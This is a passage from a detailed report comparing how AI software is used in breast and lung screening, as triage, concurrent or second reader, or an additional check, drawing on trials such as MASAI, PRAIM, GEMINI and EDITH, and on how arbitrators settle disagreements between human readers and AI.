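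The other gap is how radiologists behave on low-score cases. Hernström and colleagues write that they showed radiologists the score to introduce a "beneficial bias". Knowing how common cancer is in a batch should help readers raise fewer false alarms when it is rare and miss fewer cancers when it is common. This relies on the same influence that the Nottingham and Milan experiments treated as a hazard. The approach is reasonable if very few cancers get low scores, since a reader's reluctance to recall can then do little damage. But the radiologists' readiness to override high scores is weak evidence that they would override low ones, because the Nottingham readers also rejected false marks and still missed cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

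Lång told Allegretto that her team is running the same AI on the mammograms from the double-reading group. This will let them compare low-score examinations read by one radiologist who knew the score with those read by two radiologists who did not. If the radiologists who knew the score found noticeably fewer cancers, that would be a warning sign, but the cause could be the loss of a reader, knowledge of the score, or both. To separate these effects, a programme could have the first reader open every case without seeing a score or knowing whether a second reader will follow.

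The results also may not apply elsewhere. Eleven of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 screening examinations a year, and Swedish readers recall about 2% of women, half the English rate. Allegretto describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results, although the British EDITH trial also has a triage arm.

### A tag before the read and an alert after it

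German screening programmes tried a different arrangement in the PRAIM study, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, so the AI affected how they read but not the number of readers.

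The software, Vara MG, labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist before anyone had opened them. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5% but did not initially show radiologists which ones they were. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could keep or change the decision. In this report's terms, Vara MG was a first reader when it labelled examinations normal and a second reader when it issued alerts.

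Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision on 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts, which is a very good yield. Each alert went to one reader, and the second reader might have found the cancer independently, so Eisemann and colleagues go too far when they write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. For more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of the two readers was using the AI.

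After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was practically the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

The adjustment matters a great deal because the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some read the "normal" cases in it and then switched to their old software for the rest. This gave the control group a larger share of suspicious mammograms. The unadjusted detection rates are 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the headline effect comes from the correction. The correction is in the right direction, and the researchers checked it in several ways, but the size of the benefit is less certain than it would be from a randomised trial. Some of the researchers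 worked for Vara.

PRAIM provides some rare evidence of how people read cases that software has labelled normal. Vara tagged examinations in both groups, but only the AI viewer displayed the results with the images.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | With the AI viewer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

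Readers with the AI viewer found cancer a little over half as often in these cases. The tag may have made them less careful, which would also fit their median reading time of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. But less careful readers should also have recalled fewer women, and these readers recalled slightly more. With only 45 cancers in total and no random assignment, the difference in detection could have other causes. Some readers in the control group had also seen the tag in the worklist before they switched viewers. These figures are only enough to justify a proper experiment.

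### Routine use around Copenhagen

In November 2021 the Danish capital region made AI triage part of its routine breast screening. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a lecture by the head of the programme, gives the main goal as reducing radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. The AI counts as the first reader of a low-score mammogram and one radiologist as the second. If the radiologist disagrees with the AI, the case goes to a consensus list, where a radiologist decides. Two radiologists read all the other mammograms, with AI support.

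Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, compared 60,751 women from the year before the change with 58,246 from the year after it. Readings fell by 33.5%. The recall rate dropped from 3.09% to 2.46%, while the detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000. At first the programme used single reading only for scores up to 5, and it raised the limit to 7 after about six months.

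One problem with this before-and-after comparison is that women in the later group had waited a median of 993 days since their previous screen, against 845 in the earlier group, which gave cancers five more months to grow. Vejborg shows that detection also rose among women with similar waits of 2.33 to 2.66 years, from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer wait probably doesn't fully explain the increase.

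The fall in recalls is less impressive than it looks because the rate in the comparison year, 3.09%, was unusually high. In the screening round of 2018 to 2020, before any AI, the region recalled 2.5% of women, and with AI the programme returned to that level.

RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* reports a further objection from the editorial published with the Danish study, that follow-up could be as short as 180 days, too short to count missed cancers. A later abstract by Lauritzen, probably on the same programme, addresses this with two years of follow-up on 270,974 women. Interval cancers made up 30.3% of all cancers before AI and 26.7% with it, a decrease the abstract presents as important.

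But that percentage is 100% minus the sensitivity, so it falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. The abstract gives detection rates of 7.8 and 6.5 per 1,000. Combined, these figures give about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. As in MASAI, AI-supported screening clearly found more cancer, but there is little sign so far that fewer women were diagnosed with cancer between screens.

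The three programmes also differ in how much of the increase was in situ, where overdiagnosis is the greater worry.

| Cancers per 1,000 women | In situ, without and with AI | Invasive, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.85 and 1.28 | 4.10 and 5.09 |
| PRAIM (adjusted) | 0.8 and 1.4 | 4.8 and 5.2 |
| Danish capital region | 1.05 and 1.68 | 5.9 and 6.6 |

In situ cancers account for about 30% of the increase in MASAI, about half in Denmark and more than half in PRAIM. MASAI has the most favourable result and the best design, but it tested only one software product with one group of radiologists. Denmark used the same product.

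### Closing normal examinations without a human reader

None of the three programmes lets low-score mammograms go without a human reader. In the Danish capital region a radiologist always decides, and in MASAI at least one radiologist read every woman's mammograms. German screening follows a binding national guideline with two independent readers, and England's guidance also requires two readings. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the MASAI results do not support replacing radiologists with AI.

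In Denmark, single radiologists read 53,438 low-score examinations up to the end of 2022, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers. That is about 3,800 readings for each cancer, or 64 hours of work at a minute per reading. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination of a woman with a suspected cancer takes as long as 30 to 50 screening readings. Skipping all 53,438 readings would therefore have freed enough time for at least 1,000 such examinations, but the 14 cancers would have had longer to grow.

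All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. Only the radiologists had the older images, but giving them to the AI as well may not help much. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a layered form of mammography, in which adding earlier images did not significantly improve the AI's overall accuracy. Overall accuracy could stay flat even if a handful of cancers like the Danish ones moved out of the low-score group, so whether earlier images would help with such cancers is still an open question.

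The same Norwegian study estimated that leaving low-score examinations to the AI would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the PRAIM examinations tagged "normal", the AI group would have missed 20 of its 1,679 cancers and avoided 1,905 recalls. Its advantage in detection over the control group would have fallen from 17.6% to 16.7%.

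These calculations count only cancers that a radiologist found. They leave out any that the AI scored low and the radiologists also missed, so the AI's true miss rate is higher than 20 in 154,891. Removing the human reader does not make those cases worse, because the radiologists had missed them too.

An older Danish simulation suggests why the idea is limited to normal results. Vejborg describes a test on 114,421 past examinations in which the AI replaced all the human readers, with its threshold set to match their sensitivity. False alarms rose from 2,107 to 5,825. In a second version, the AI cleared only the lowest-risk examinations, recalled the highest-risk women directly and left the rest to two radiologists. Sensitivity was 69.7%, against 70.8% for the radiologists alone, and false alarms fell by about a quarter. A founder of the company that makes the software took part in this work.

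The best recent evidence comes from a prospective trial of 31,301 women, published in *Nature Medicine* and described in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*. The AI strategy excluded low-risk examinations from human reading and reduced the workload by 63.6%. The researchers used a paired design, applying both the AI strategy and the standard one to the same women. Pairing is efficient, and it protects participants because human readers in the standard strategy can still catch cancers in the examinations the AI excludes. But because humans read every mammogram, the trial can't show what happens to women whose mammograms go unread.

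At present, a second reader may catch a missed breast cancer within days. If software has closed the examination as normal, the cancer is found when the woman notices a lump, or at her next screen two or three years later. The programme then has to link the diagnosis to the old examination, retrieve the software's score and ask radiologists whether the cancer was visible.

Monitoring the interval cancer rate would give poor warning of a problem. The 14 Danish cancers came from 79,270 screens, or 0.18 per 1,000. If all of them had become interval cancers, a rate like the one in MASAI's double-reading group would have risen by a tenth. Ruling out a rise of a fifth took more than 100,000 women in MASAI.

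Radiologists could instead read a random sample of the closed examinations. A 10% sample of the Danish low-score group would take about 5,300 readings and find one or two cancers. If the AI's miss rate doubled, the sample would find about three, and nobody could distinguish that from chance. Sampling examinations just below the cut-off would probably find more cancers per reading, but it would miss any tumour to which the AI gave its lowest score.

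In MASAI, 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group were prompted by symptoms the woman had reported. Software that scores only the images would close some of those examinations as normal, so a programme would have to send every woman who reports a symptom such as a lump to a human reader, whatever her score.

Software updates are a further difficulty because the evidence comes from particular versions. The Danish programme has moved from Transpara 1.7.0, the version used in MASAI, to 2.1.0, and Vara updated its models three times during PRAIM. Before each update, a programme could run the new version on a fixed set of past cancers, starting with the 14 that only a radiologist caught, and check how many it would close as normal.

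## AI as second reader after an independent human read

An AI that comes in only after the human reader has decided can expose a mistake it did not help cause, whereas triage lets the AI influence a reading before any radiologist has opened the images. The term "second reader" covers three designs, which differ greatly in how much human time they save or add.

A programme with double reading can replace its second human reader with AI. This saves one human reading for nearly every woman, but the programme misses the cancers that only the second human would have caught, and it usually has more disagreements to settle.

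Where one radiologist reads each examination, a hospital can have AI check it after the radiologist has decided. This design can only add time, because the radiologist still reads every examination. In the earlier example of 10,000 women, where the radiologist's and the AI's errors are independent, the AI flags 587 examinations that the radiologist passed. Someone has to review all 587 again to find the 16 women who have cancer.

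AI can also check the joint decision of two humans. The number of second looks is about the same, but the second human has already found some of the cancers that the first missed, so it takes more looks to find each additional cancer.

### The record of computer-aided detection

The oldest of these designs uses software to check a lone radiologist. Computer-aided detection (CAD), an earlier generation of software, marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and in the 2000s its makers sold it as a second reader. The radiologist was supposed to read the images first, then switch on the marks and look again at each marked spot. American insurers paid extra for CAD, and most clinics in the country came to use it.

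Two large American studies found little benefit from computer-aided detection (CAD). *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) followed 43 facilities, 7 of which introduced CAD. At those seven, the cancer detection rate stayed at about 4.2 per 1,000 while specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. *Diagnostic accuracy of digital screening mammography with and without computer-aided detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with CAD to about 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 either way. Among radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

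Neither study was randomised, so differences between clinics could have hidden a small benefit. A large one should have been visible at this scale.

The most likely explanation is the number of false marks. Early products put around two marks on a typical examination, or 2,000 per 1,000 women, to flag perhaps one cancer that the radiologist had overlooked. Readers who dismiss marks all day will probably dismiss the useful one too, as some did in the Strasbourg experiment. Busy radiologists may also have switched on the marks before finishing their own read, or read less carefully because the software was going to check, but neither could be observed in the American studies.

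CAD did better in the 2008 British trial, where one reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the recall rate was higher with CAD (3.9% against 3.4%). So the design could work when readers followed a trial protocol, even with weak software. But Kelly and colleagues conclude from the CAD years that software can have blind spots that go unnoticed long after hospitals adopt it.

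### Second and concurrent reading of lung scans

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 17 studies of AI for lung nodules on CT, small spots that are usually harmless but can be early cancers. Two of the studies tested both orders for radiologists working alone. Radiologists found about two percentage points more of the nodules when they read the scan before seeing the AI's results than when they had the results from the start.

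The difference in time was much larger. Across the six studies that measured it, AI as a second reader lengthened reporting by 11% to 26%, while concurrent reading shortened it by 11.3% to 30%. A scan that normally takes ten minutes to report would take 11.1 to 12.6 minutes with second reading and 7.0 to 8.9 minutes with concurrent reading. For a radiologist who reads 20 such scans a day, concurrent reading would save between 45 minutes and almost two hours compared with second reading. These ranges come from different studies with different software, so the gap in any one hospital could fall outside them.

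Ewals and colleagues conclude that concurrent reading is much more feasible than second reading because radiologists' schedules are so full. That seems fair for nodules. In a large American screening trial that they cite, 96.4% of positive results were benign, so most of the additional nodules would lead only to follow-up scans. The case for second reading would be stronger if the extra two points of sensitivity came mostly from cancers, but overall nodule sensitivity doesn't measure that. It also combines scans that the AI reads correctly with scans on which it misses something, and the reading order should matter most when the AI misses something.

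The evidence is weak. All 17 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In one of them, sensitivity appeared to rise from 34.2% to 88.4% with AI because the researchers counted every nodule marked by either the AI or a radiologist as real. Flaws of this kind could easily produce a difference of two percentage points.

### A specialist behind the AI

American breast screening also starts with one radiologist per examination. The company DeepHealth has tried to get some of the benefit of a second human reader without paying for one on every case. McCabe and colleagues published the latest results in *Radiology* in July 2026. According to the company's summary, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), the study covers more than 577,000 screening examinations that 95 radiologists interpreted at 109 sites. *Equitable impact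 of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same deployment, describes the steps in the workflow.

1. The radiologist reads the examination with the AI's result on display. It consists of one of four levels of suspicion and boxes around suspicious areas.
2. The radiologist decides whether to recall the woman.
3. If the radiologist does not recall her and the AI's score is above a set threshold, the software sends the examination to a breast imaging specialist. The company calls this the Safeguard Review.
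4. If the specialist also finds the examination suspicious, the first radiologist receives the specialist's comments and makes the final decision.

The first step is concurrent reading, the term used in *Large scale deployment of a multistage AI driven workflow*, an abstract on the company's website. The workflow is therefore an AI-first design with a second human added for some cases. Nobody in it reads independently of the AI, because the first reader uses the AI concurrently and the specialist knows that an examination was sent on because the AI found it suspicious.

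The review can therefore catch a cancer that the AI flagged and the first radiologist dismissed. If the AI scores a cancer low, the case does not go to review, and the only radiologist who reads it has just seen the low score.

| | Before | With the AI workflow |
|---|---|---|
| All radiologists: cancers found per 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| All radiologists: recall rate | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| General radiologists: cancers found per 1,000 (adjusted) | 3.76 | 4.99 |
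| General radiologists: recall rate (adjusted) | 9.06% | 10.40% |

The figures for all radiologists come from Louis and colleagues, and those for general radiologists from McCabe and colleagues. Across all radiologists, the workflow was associated with about six more recalls for each additional cancer found, a good trade-off in a country that recalls one woman in nine. Breast imaging specialists, who found 4.76 cancers per 1,000 with the workflow, did not improve significantly.

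Only 8.0% of examinations (16,763 of 208,891) went to a specialist. Louis and colleagues point out that detection still rose by 21.6%, more than the 11% that earlier research associated with double reading of every American examination. That increase includes the effect of showing the AI's marks to the first radiologist on every examination, so not all of it can be attributed to the specialist review. Even if every additional cancer had come from the review, each would have taken about 80 specialist reads. According to Hall, the editorial published with the *Radiology* paper also raised concerns about the review's efficiency.

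This was a before-and-after comparison of women screened between September 2021 and May 2022 and women screened between August and December 2022. After adjustment for age, race, breast density and radiologist, the increase was 1.29 cancers per 1,000 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 2.23), so the true size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The radiologists also knew that a specialist might review their decisions, which could have changed how readily they recalled women. McCabe and colleagues had no data on cancers missed at screening or on interval cancers. McCabe worked for DeepHealth, as did seven of the earlier paper's nine authors.

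Radiologists in both periods of this study had access to conventional CAD, so whatever the new workflow added was on top of CAD.

### Replacing the second human

European programmes already pay for two readers, so the appeal of AI there is that it could replace one. The largest recent British evidence is a study by Kelly and colleagues of 115,973 past examinations, the first paper from the AIMS (AI in Mammography Screening) research programme. They ran Google's software on images from 2015 and 2016 and compared its results with the first human reader's original decisions. The AI flagged more cancers (9.33 against 7.54 per 1,000 women), but it also flagged more women overall (6.5% against 5.5%).

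The AI flagged 25.0% of the interval cancers, which the screening programme had missed, but it marked the right spot in only 58.1% of those it flagged. A radiologist who followed the AI's mark would therefore have been looking at the tumour in roughly one in seven interval cancers, so the 25.0% figure overstates how many of these women an AI would have helped.

The AI did best with women who had never been screened before. It flagged 7.1% of them, compared with 11.8% for the first human reader, and its detection rate was slightly higher (10.0 against 9.2 per 1,000), though that difference could be chance. Among women who had been screened before, the AI flagged more than the human did. Radiologists compare the current images with previous ones, while the software uses only the current images, so radiologists lose this advantage on a first screen. A programme could use AI as second reader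 for first screens only, but these were just 16,104 of the 115,973 examinations, so the saving would be small.

Kelly and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if the AI had replaced the second reader.

| | Two humans | One human and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human reads before arbitration | 249,916 | 133,943 |
| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 |
| Total workload, counting an arbitration as five reads | 288,616 | 195,983 |

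The workload falls by 32%. Extra arbitrations offset about a fifth of the reads the AI saves. The AI also could not process the examinations of about 9,000 women, for reasons such as breast implants or missing views, so these still need two human readers.

The 32% saving assumes that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary read, based on a 2005 study in which an ordinary read took 25 seconds and an arbitration 132. In Aberdeen, where the GEMINI study took place, ordinary reads average 30 to 60 seconds and arbitrations 60 to 120. If arbitration took only twice as long, the saving would be about 40%. In a service where a panel of several people arbitrates, it would be near 32% again.

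The simulation also estimated cancer detection at 10.2 per 1,000, up from between 8.5 and 8.7 with two human readers. This estimate counts cancers that the human or the AI would have sent forward, but ignores the possibility that arbitrators would look at the AI's mark and disagree. In the companion study by Warren and colleagues, real arbitrators' decisions eliminated most of the gain.

ScreenTrustCAD, the Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues, had already prospectively tested replacing one of two radiologists with AI. Two radiologists and the AI all read the examinations of the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on identical cases. Radiologists decided what to do about the women the AI flagged. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into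 breast cancer screening* summarises the result as 4% more cancers with a 4% lower recall rate.

This is better evidence than any simulation because the AI's opinion led to real decisions. Its weakness is that every woman still had two human readers, so no radiologist in the study read a mammogram knowing that software would be the only other reader, as radiologists would every day in a programme that adopted the design.

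A Danish simulation had a less favourable result. RSNA's *Easing Workload Pressures While Maintaining Cancer Detection Accuracy* describes how Elhakim and colleagues tested three ways of using AI on more than 249,000 past examinations from southern Denmark. Replacing the second reader with AI cut the reading workload by 48.7% and recalls by 2.2%, but it also lowered sensitivity by 1.5%, a statistically significant loss. Replacing the first reader instead cut the workload by almost the same amount without reducing detection.

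The software was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from which human remained. According to the Danish study, differences in radiologists' experience influenced the results, and the simplest explanation is that the second readers were better on average. A programme that plans to replace its second readers with AI should first check who they are. If it pairs a junior first reader with a senior second reader, the change removes the senior radiologist from most cases. It could instead have senior radiologists read alone with the AI, but junior radiologists would then lose the practice they need to gain experience.

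In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière review the different ways to integrate AI and give another reason to be sceptical of replacement. They conclude that triage consistently halves the workload without harming detection, while replacing the second human may only shift the work to arbitration. Kelly and colleagues' figures suggest that this view of replacement is too pessimistic, since most of the saving remains even at five reads per arbitration. But the saving shrinks quickly if the AI flags more women than planned, as it did at two London services.

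### A threshold that no longer fitted

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the software at 12 London screening sites belonging to those two services. The AI read 9,266 new examinations without affecting anyone's care. It finished a median of 17.7 minutes after the woman's screening, while the first human read came about two days later. A live service would have to hide the AI result for those two days to keep the human read independent.

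The researchers had set each service's threshold using images from around 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging far more women than intended, so they raised the threshold.

| Share of women flagged | First human reader, before | AI, before | First human reader, after | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10% |

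The target allowed the AI to exceed the first human reader by at most two percentage points. Service 1 met it after the change, but service 2 was still well above it.

At service 2, the first threshold flagged about 50 more women per 1,000 than the target allowed. In a live service, if all of them had gone to arbitration and each arbitration took as much work as five reads, the extra work would have equalled 250 reads per 1,000 women, a quarter of what the AI saves by replacing the second human reader.

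The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts as well as it had in the older images, but its scores had drifted upwards, so a fixed threshold flagged more healthy women. New X-ray machines are one likely cause. In the retrospective data, the AI flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older machine and 10.9% of those imaged on its successor from the same manufacturer. The human readers had changed too, recalling fewer healthy women than eight years earlier, particularly at service 2.

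A human second reader adapts to a new machine after a few weeks of looking at its images, but software with a fixed threshold needs someone to notice the change and adjust it. Noticing is hard because the share of women flagged varied a lot from week to week even when nothing had changed, and there are far too few cancers in two weeks to show whether detection has suffered. Kelly and colleagues could adjust the threshold quickly because the flag rate was so far off. If the AI instead flagged fewer women and missed more cancers, the change would save work and raise fewer complaints.

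There were also more mundane obstacles. Eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed used paper to track which reading came next. The national screening software could not record an AI's result automatically, and it required a reason for each recall, which the AI does not give.

### Adding AI after two humans

In the GEMINI study, Aberdeen's screening service kept both human readers and used AI to check their joint decision. The study covered 10,889 women screened between February and October 2023. Readers and arbitrators could not see the AI's result during ordinary double reading. The software released its result only when it would have recalled a woman the humans had decided not to recall. This happened in 1,345 cases, or 12.4%.

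Two or three senior readers then looked at each of these cases together, with the AI's marks on the images. They recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, seven of them invasive. These additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis about as often as recalls in the service's ordinary screening (20% against 21.9%).

| Length of the review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
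| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

If each review lasted the midpoint of its time band, the reviews took about 12 hours in total, or a little over an hour per cancer found. With two or three people at each review, that is two to three hours of senior staff time per cancer. This seems a small amount of time to find a cancer that two readers had missed, although it excludes time spent in assessment clinics on the 44 women who did not have cancer.

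In just over half of the dismissed cases, the readers saw no change from the woman's earlier mammograms. This fits the British finding that the AI performs worst on women who have been screened before. Software that could use earlier images might make many of these reviews unnecessary.

An arbitrator had already reviewed four of the 11 cancers and decided against a recall, so the AI's additional read caught some errors of judgment as well as oversights. The result also shows that experienced readers can reverse a recorded "normal" when an AI prompts them, which the veterinary radiologists almost never did. The Aberdeen reviewers had an easier task in one respect, because they were often reconsidering a colleague's decision rather than their own. They also had instructions to recall women with subtle changes.

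The reviews compare well with those of the CAD era. For every 1,000 women, CAD produced around 2,000 marks for readers to dismiss, while the Aberdeen readers had 124 examinations to review and found one additional cancer among them.

GEMINI's headline results cover 17 ways of using the AI, but only the additional read just described ran live. The researchers simulated another version of it with a higher threshold, five designs in which the AI replaces the second reader for some cases, and ten combinations of the two approaches. They call the replacement designs triage, although the AI's score alone does not decide how many humans read an examination. In the most important version, the AI replaces the second reader only if neither the first reader nor the AI flags the examination as suspicious. Otherwise, a second human reads the images.

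| Design | How GEMINI tested it | Cancers found | Recalls | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additional read after two humans | Live | +10.4% | +11.3% | +6% |
| The same with a higher threshold | Simulated | +9.4% | +9.3% | +4% |
| AI replaces the second reader when it and the first both pass the case | Simulated | No change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Replacement and additional read combined (the primary design) | Partly live | +10.4% | −0.8% | −31% |

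The second row shows how steeply the number of reviews rises at a low threshold. The higher threshold would have required 449 fewer reviews (896 instead of 1,345) but missed one more cancer.

The primary design found more cancers without increasing recalls. It would reduce reading by 31% if one person did each additional review, but the actual reviews had two or three people. The saving falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three. A single reviewer might have found fewer than 11 cancers.

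Most of the saving was simulated. Like the triage simulations, this one reuses decisions made under other conditions, since the first readers knew that a colleague would read every case after them. In practice, no other human would look at the images of most women whom the first reader passed. The live result is much more secure, because an additional read after the humans have finished cannot lower the number of cancers they find unless the AI's presence makes them careless.

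A timeout in an old computer system kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI, and the software rejected another 1,260 examinations as outside its intended use. These failures reduced the benefit, and the gain across everyone who came for screening would be smaller than 10%. The researchers were also unable to recalibrate the threshold before the start, as the vendor had recommended, and the AI flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier test at the same site. Researchers do not yet know whether detecting the additional cancers will lead to fewer interval cancers, because three years of follow-up are not yet available.

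### The EDITH trial

No large randomised trial has yet tested the replacement design in Britain. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) is meant to do so. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, recruitment began in November 2026 in Cambridge, the first of 30 sites. The trial's public registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), gives a target of 660,000 women and three arms of equal size.

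| Arm | Human readers | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | Two | Nothing |
| AI as second reader | One | Reads after the human, in place of the second reader |
| Triage | One if the AI's score is low, two if it is high | Scores the images first, and the readers know the result |

Disagreements go to arbitration in every arm. In the triage arm, examinations with a very high score always go there, whatever the readers think.

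In the first AI arm of the EDITH trial, AI replaces the second reader, according to the registry's objectives. University of Warwick's *Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH)* says the software in this arm looks for cancers that the expert might have missed, which could be misread as the Aberdeen design, where AI is added after two human readers. EDITH has no such arm, so it will not show whether the Aberdeen gain holds up elsewhere.

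The trial randomises clinic days, so all the women screened at a centre on one day are in the same arm. Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random, in both AI arms. Women whose images the AI cannot read get two human readers but still count in the arm to which they were assigned. Counting them this way is the right choice for a health service because it measures how well the workflow performs for everyone who attends.

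Compared with double reading, each AI arm has to find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure based on the Swedish MASAI trial, and recall no more than two additional women per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each arm, the margin of error on a difference in detection is roughly 0.6 per 1,000, ignoring the grouping by clinic day. Taken literally, the registry's hypothesis requires the trial to show that the true gain is at least one per 1,000, which would take an observed gain of about 1.6. An AI arm could therefore find significantly more cancers than double reading and still miss the detection target.

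The recall limit may be the harder one to meet with AI as second reader. In the retrospective British data, the AI flagged 10 more women per 1,000 than the first human reader, so arbitrators would have to dismiss most of the extra cases without missing the extra cancers.

The plan compares each AI arm with double reading, not with the other AI arm. The numbers would still allow a useful direct comparison of AI-first and AI-second reading in the same centres, with the same software and radiologists, which no trial has yet provided. A difference between the arms would not be due to reading order alone, because they also differ in how many humans read the suspicious cases.

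Enrolment is due to end in November 2028, and the main analysis will come before interval cancers are known. The researchers will wait to analyse those until the women have had another screen or more than three years have passed, so that result is unlikely before the end of 2031. With 220,000 women per arm and about 3 interval cancers per 1,000, the trial should be able to detect a change in the interval cancer rate of a little over a tenth, which is considerably more precise than MASAI.

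## Arbitration when human and AI disagree

When an AI replaces one of two human readers, arbitrators usually have more disagreements to settle. They also control how much the AI adds, because a cancer that only the AI flagged leads to a recall only if they agree with the flag. In the London study by Warren and colleagues, arbitrators often rejected such flags, and it is hard to tell how much of this was good judgement rather than distrust of software.

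### What to hide from an arbitrator

"Blinded" arbitration can mean three things, one of which is that the service hides the earlier opinions altogether. The arbitrator then reads the images as if nobody had read them before, and in effect casts the third vote. This prevents anchoring on either opinion, but it also removes the marks and notes that show what worried the earlier reader. If one reader has overlooked a faint cancer, the arbitrator has to find it without that help and may overlook it too.

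A service can instead show the opinions but hide who gave them. This would prevent the deference to more experienced colleagues that de Vries et al. found in Scotland. However, the arbitrator could no longer consider a colleague's track record, which is evidence too.

The service can also hide which opinion came from the AI by presenting both in the same format, as the Strasbourg experiment did with its identical boxes. The arbitrator then can't accept or dismiss an opinion just because software produced it, but also can't allow for the software's typical mistakes. For example, an arbitrator who knows that the AI wasn't given the earlier mammograms can more safely discount a shadow it flagged if that shadow has looked the same for six years.

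If the two readers are about equally reliable, knowing which one flagged a case does little to help the arbitrator estimate how likely cancer is. In the hypothetical screening round of 10,000 women, about one in 37 of the women flagged only by the AI has cancer, compared with one in 32 of those flagged only by the human. Knowing which reader flagged the case is more useful for judging what kind of mistake to look for.

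None of these measures hides that the case is disputed. At a centre that arbitrates only disagreements, an arbitrator who sees no AI marks can infer that the human wanted a recall. Mixing in undisputed cases would conceal the dispute, but each one takes arbitration time.

### Adjudication in cancer drug trials

Trials of cancer drugs have a more formal version of this process. Many measure how long patients' tumours take to grow, so their results depend on how radiologists interpret a series of scans. A radiologist who knows that a patient is on the new drug may be inclined to see improvement. In *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), the FDA says it expects readers in randomised trials not to know who received which treatment, and anticipates that most will also work without patients' clinical data.

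In *Blinded Independent Central Review (BICR) in New Therapeutic Lung Cancer Trials* (2021), Beaumont, Iannessi and colleagues analysed six trials with 1,833 patients. Two radiologists read each patient's scans without knowing the treatment, the other reader's results or the conclusion of the doctors running the trial. They followed RECIST, a set of rules for deciding whether tumours have shrunk or grown. If they disagreed in a way the trial's plan had defined in advance, a third radiologist, who also didn't know the treatment, reviewed both assessments, endorsed one and gave a reason.

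The two readers disagreed about when the cancer had progressed for 32.9% of patients, even though they used the same rules. Adjudicators and medical monitors attributed 74.2% of the adjudicated differences to medically justifiable judgement rather than error. For instance, a lymph node that grows from 9 mm to 11 mm crosses the 10 mm limit in the rules, but a slightly smaller measurement would leave it below the limit.

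Screening panels work with much more information than drug trial panels. An English screening panel can see the readers' notes, earlier mammograms and usually the readers' names. The difference makes sense because a drug trial compares groups. Random reading errors in both groups mostly make a real effect harder to detect, while a bias towards one treatment could make a useless drug look effective. A screening panel decides what happens to a particular woman, and withholding her older images or a note about a lump could delay her diagnosis.

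The two readers in a drug trial are also meant to be interchangeable. *What are RECIST 1.1 progressions made of?*, an analysis of five lung cancer trials, describes a pool of radiologists chosen to be similar, all with at least ten years' experience. A human and an AI are not interchangeable, so an arbitrator has some reason to treat their opinions differently.

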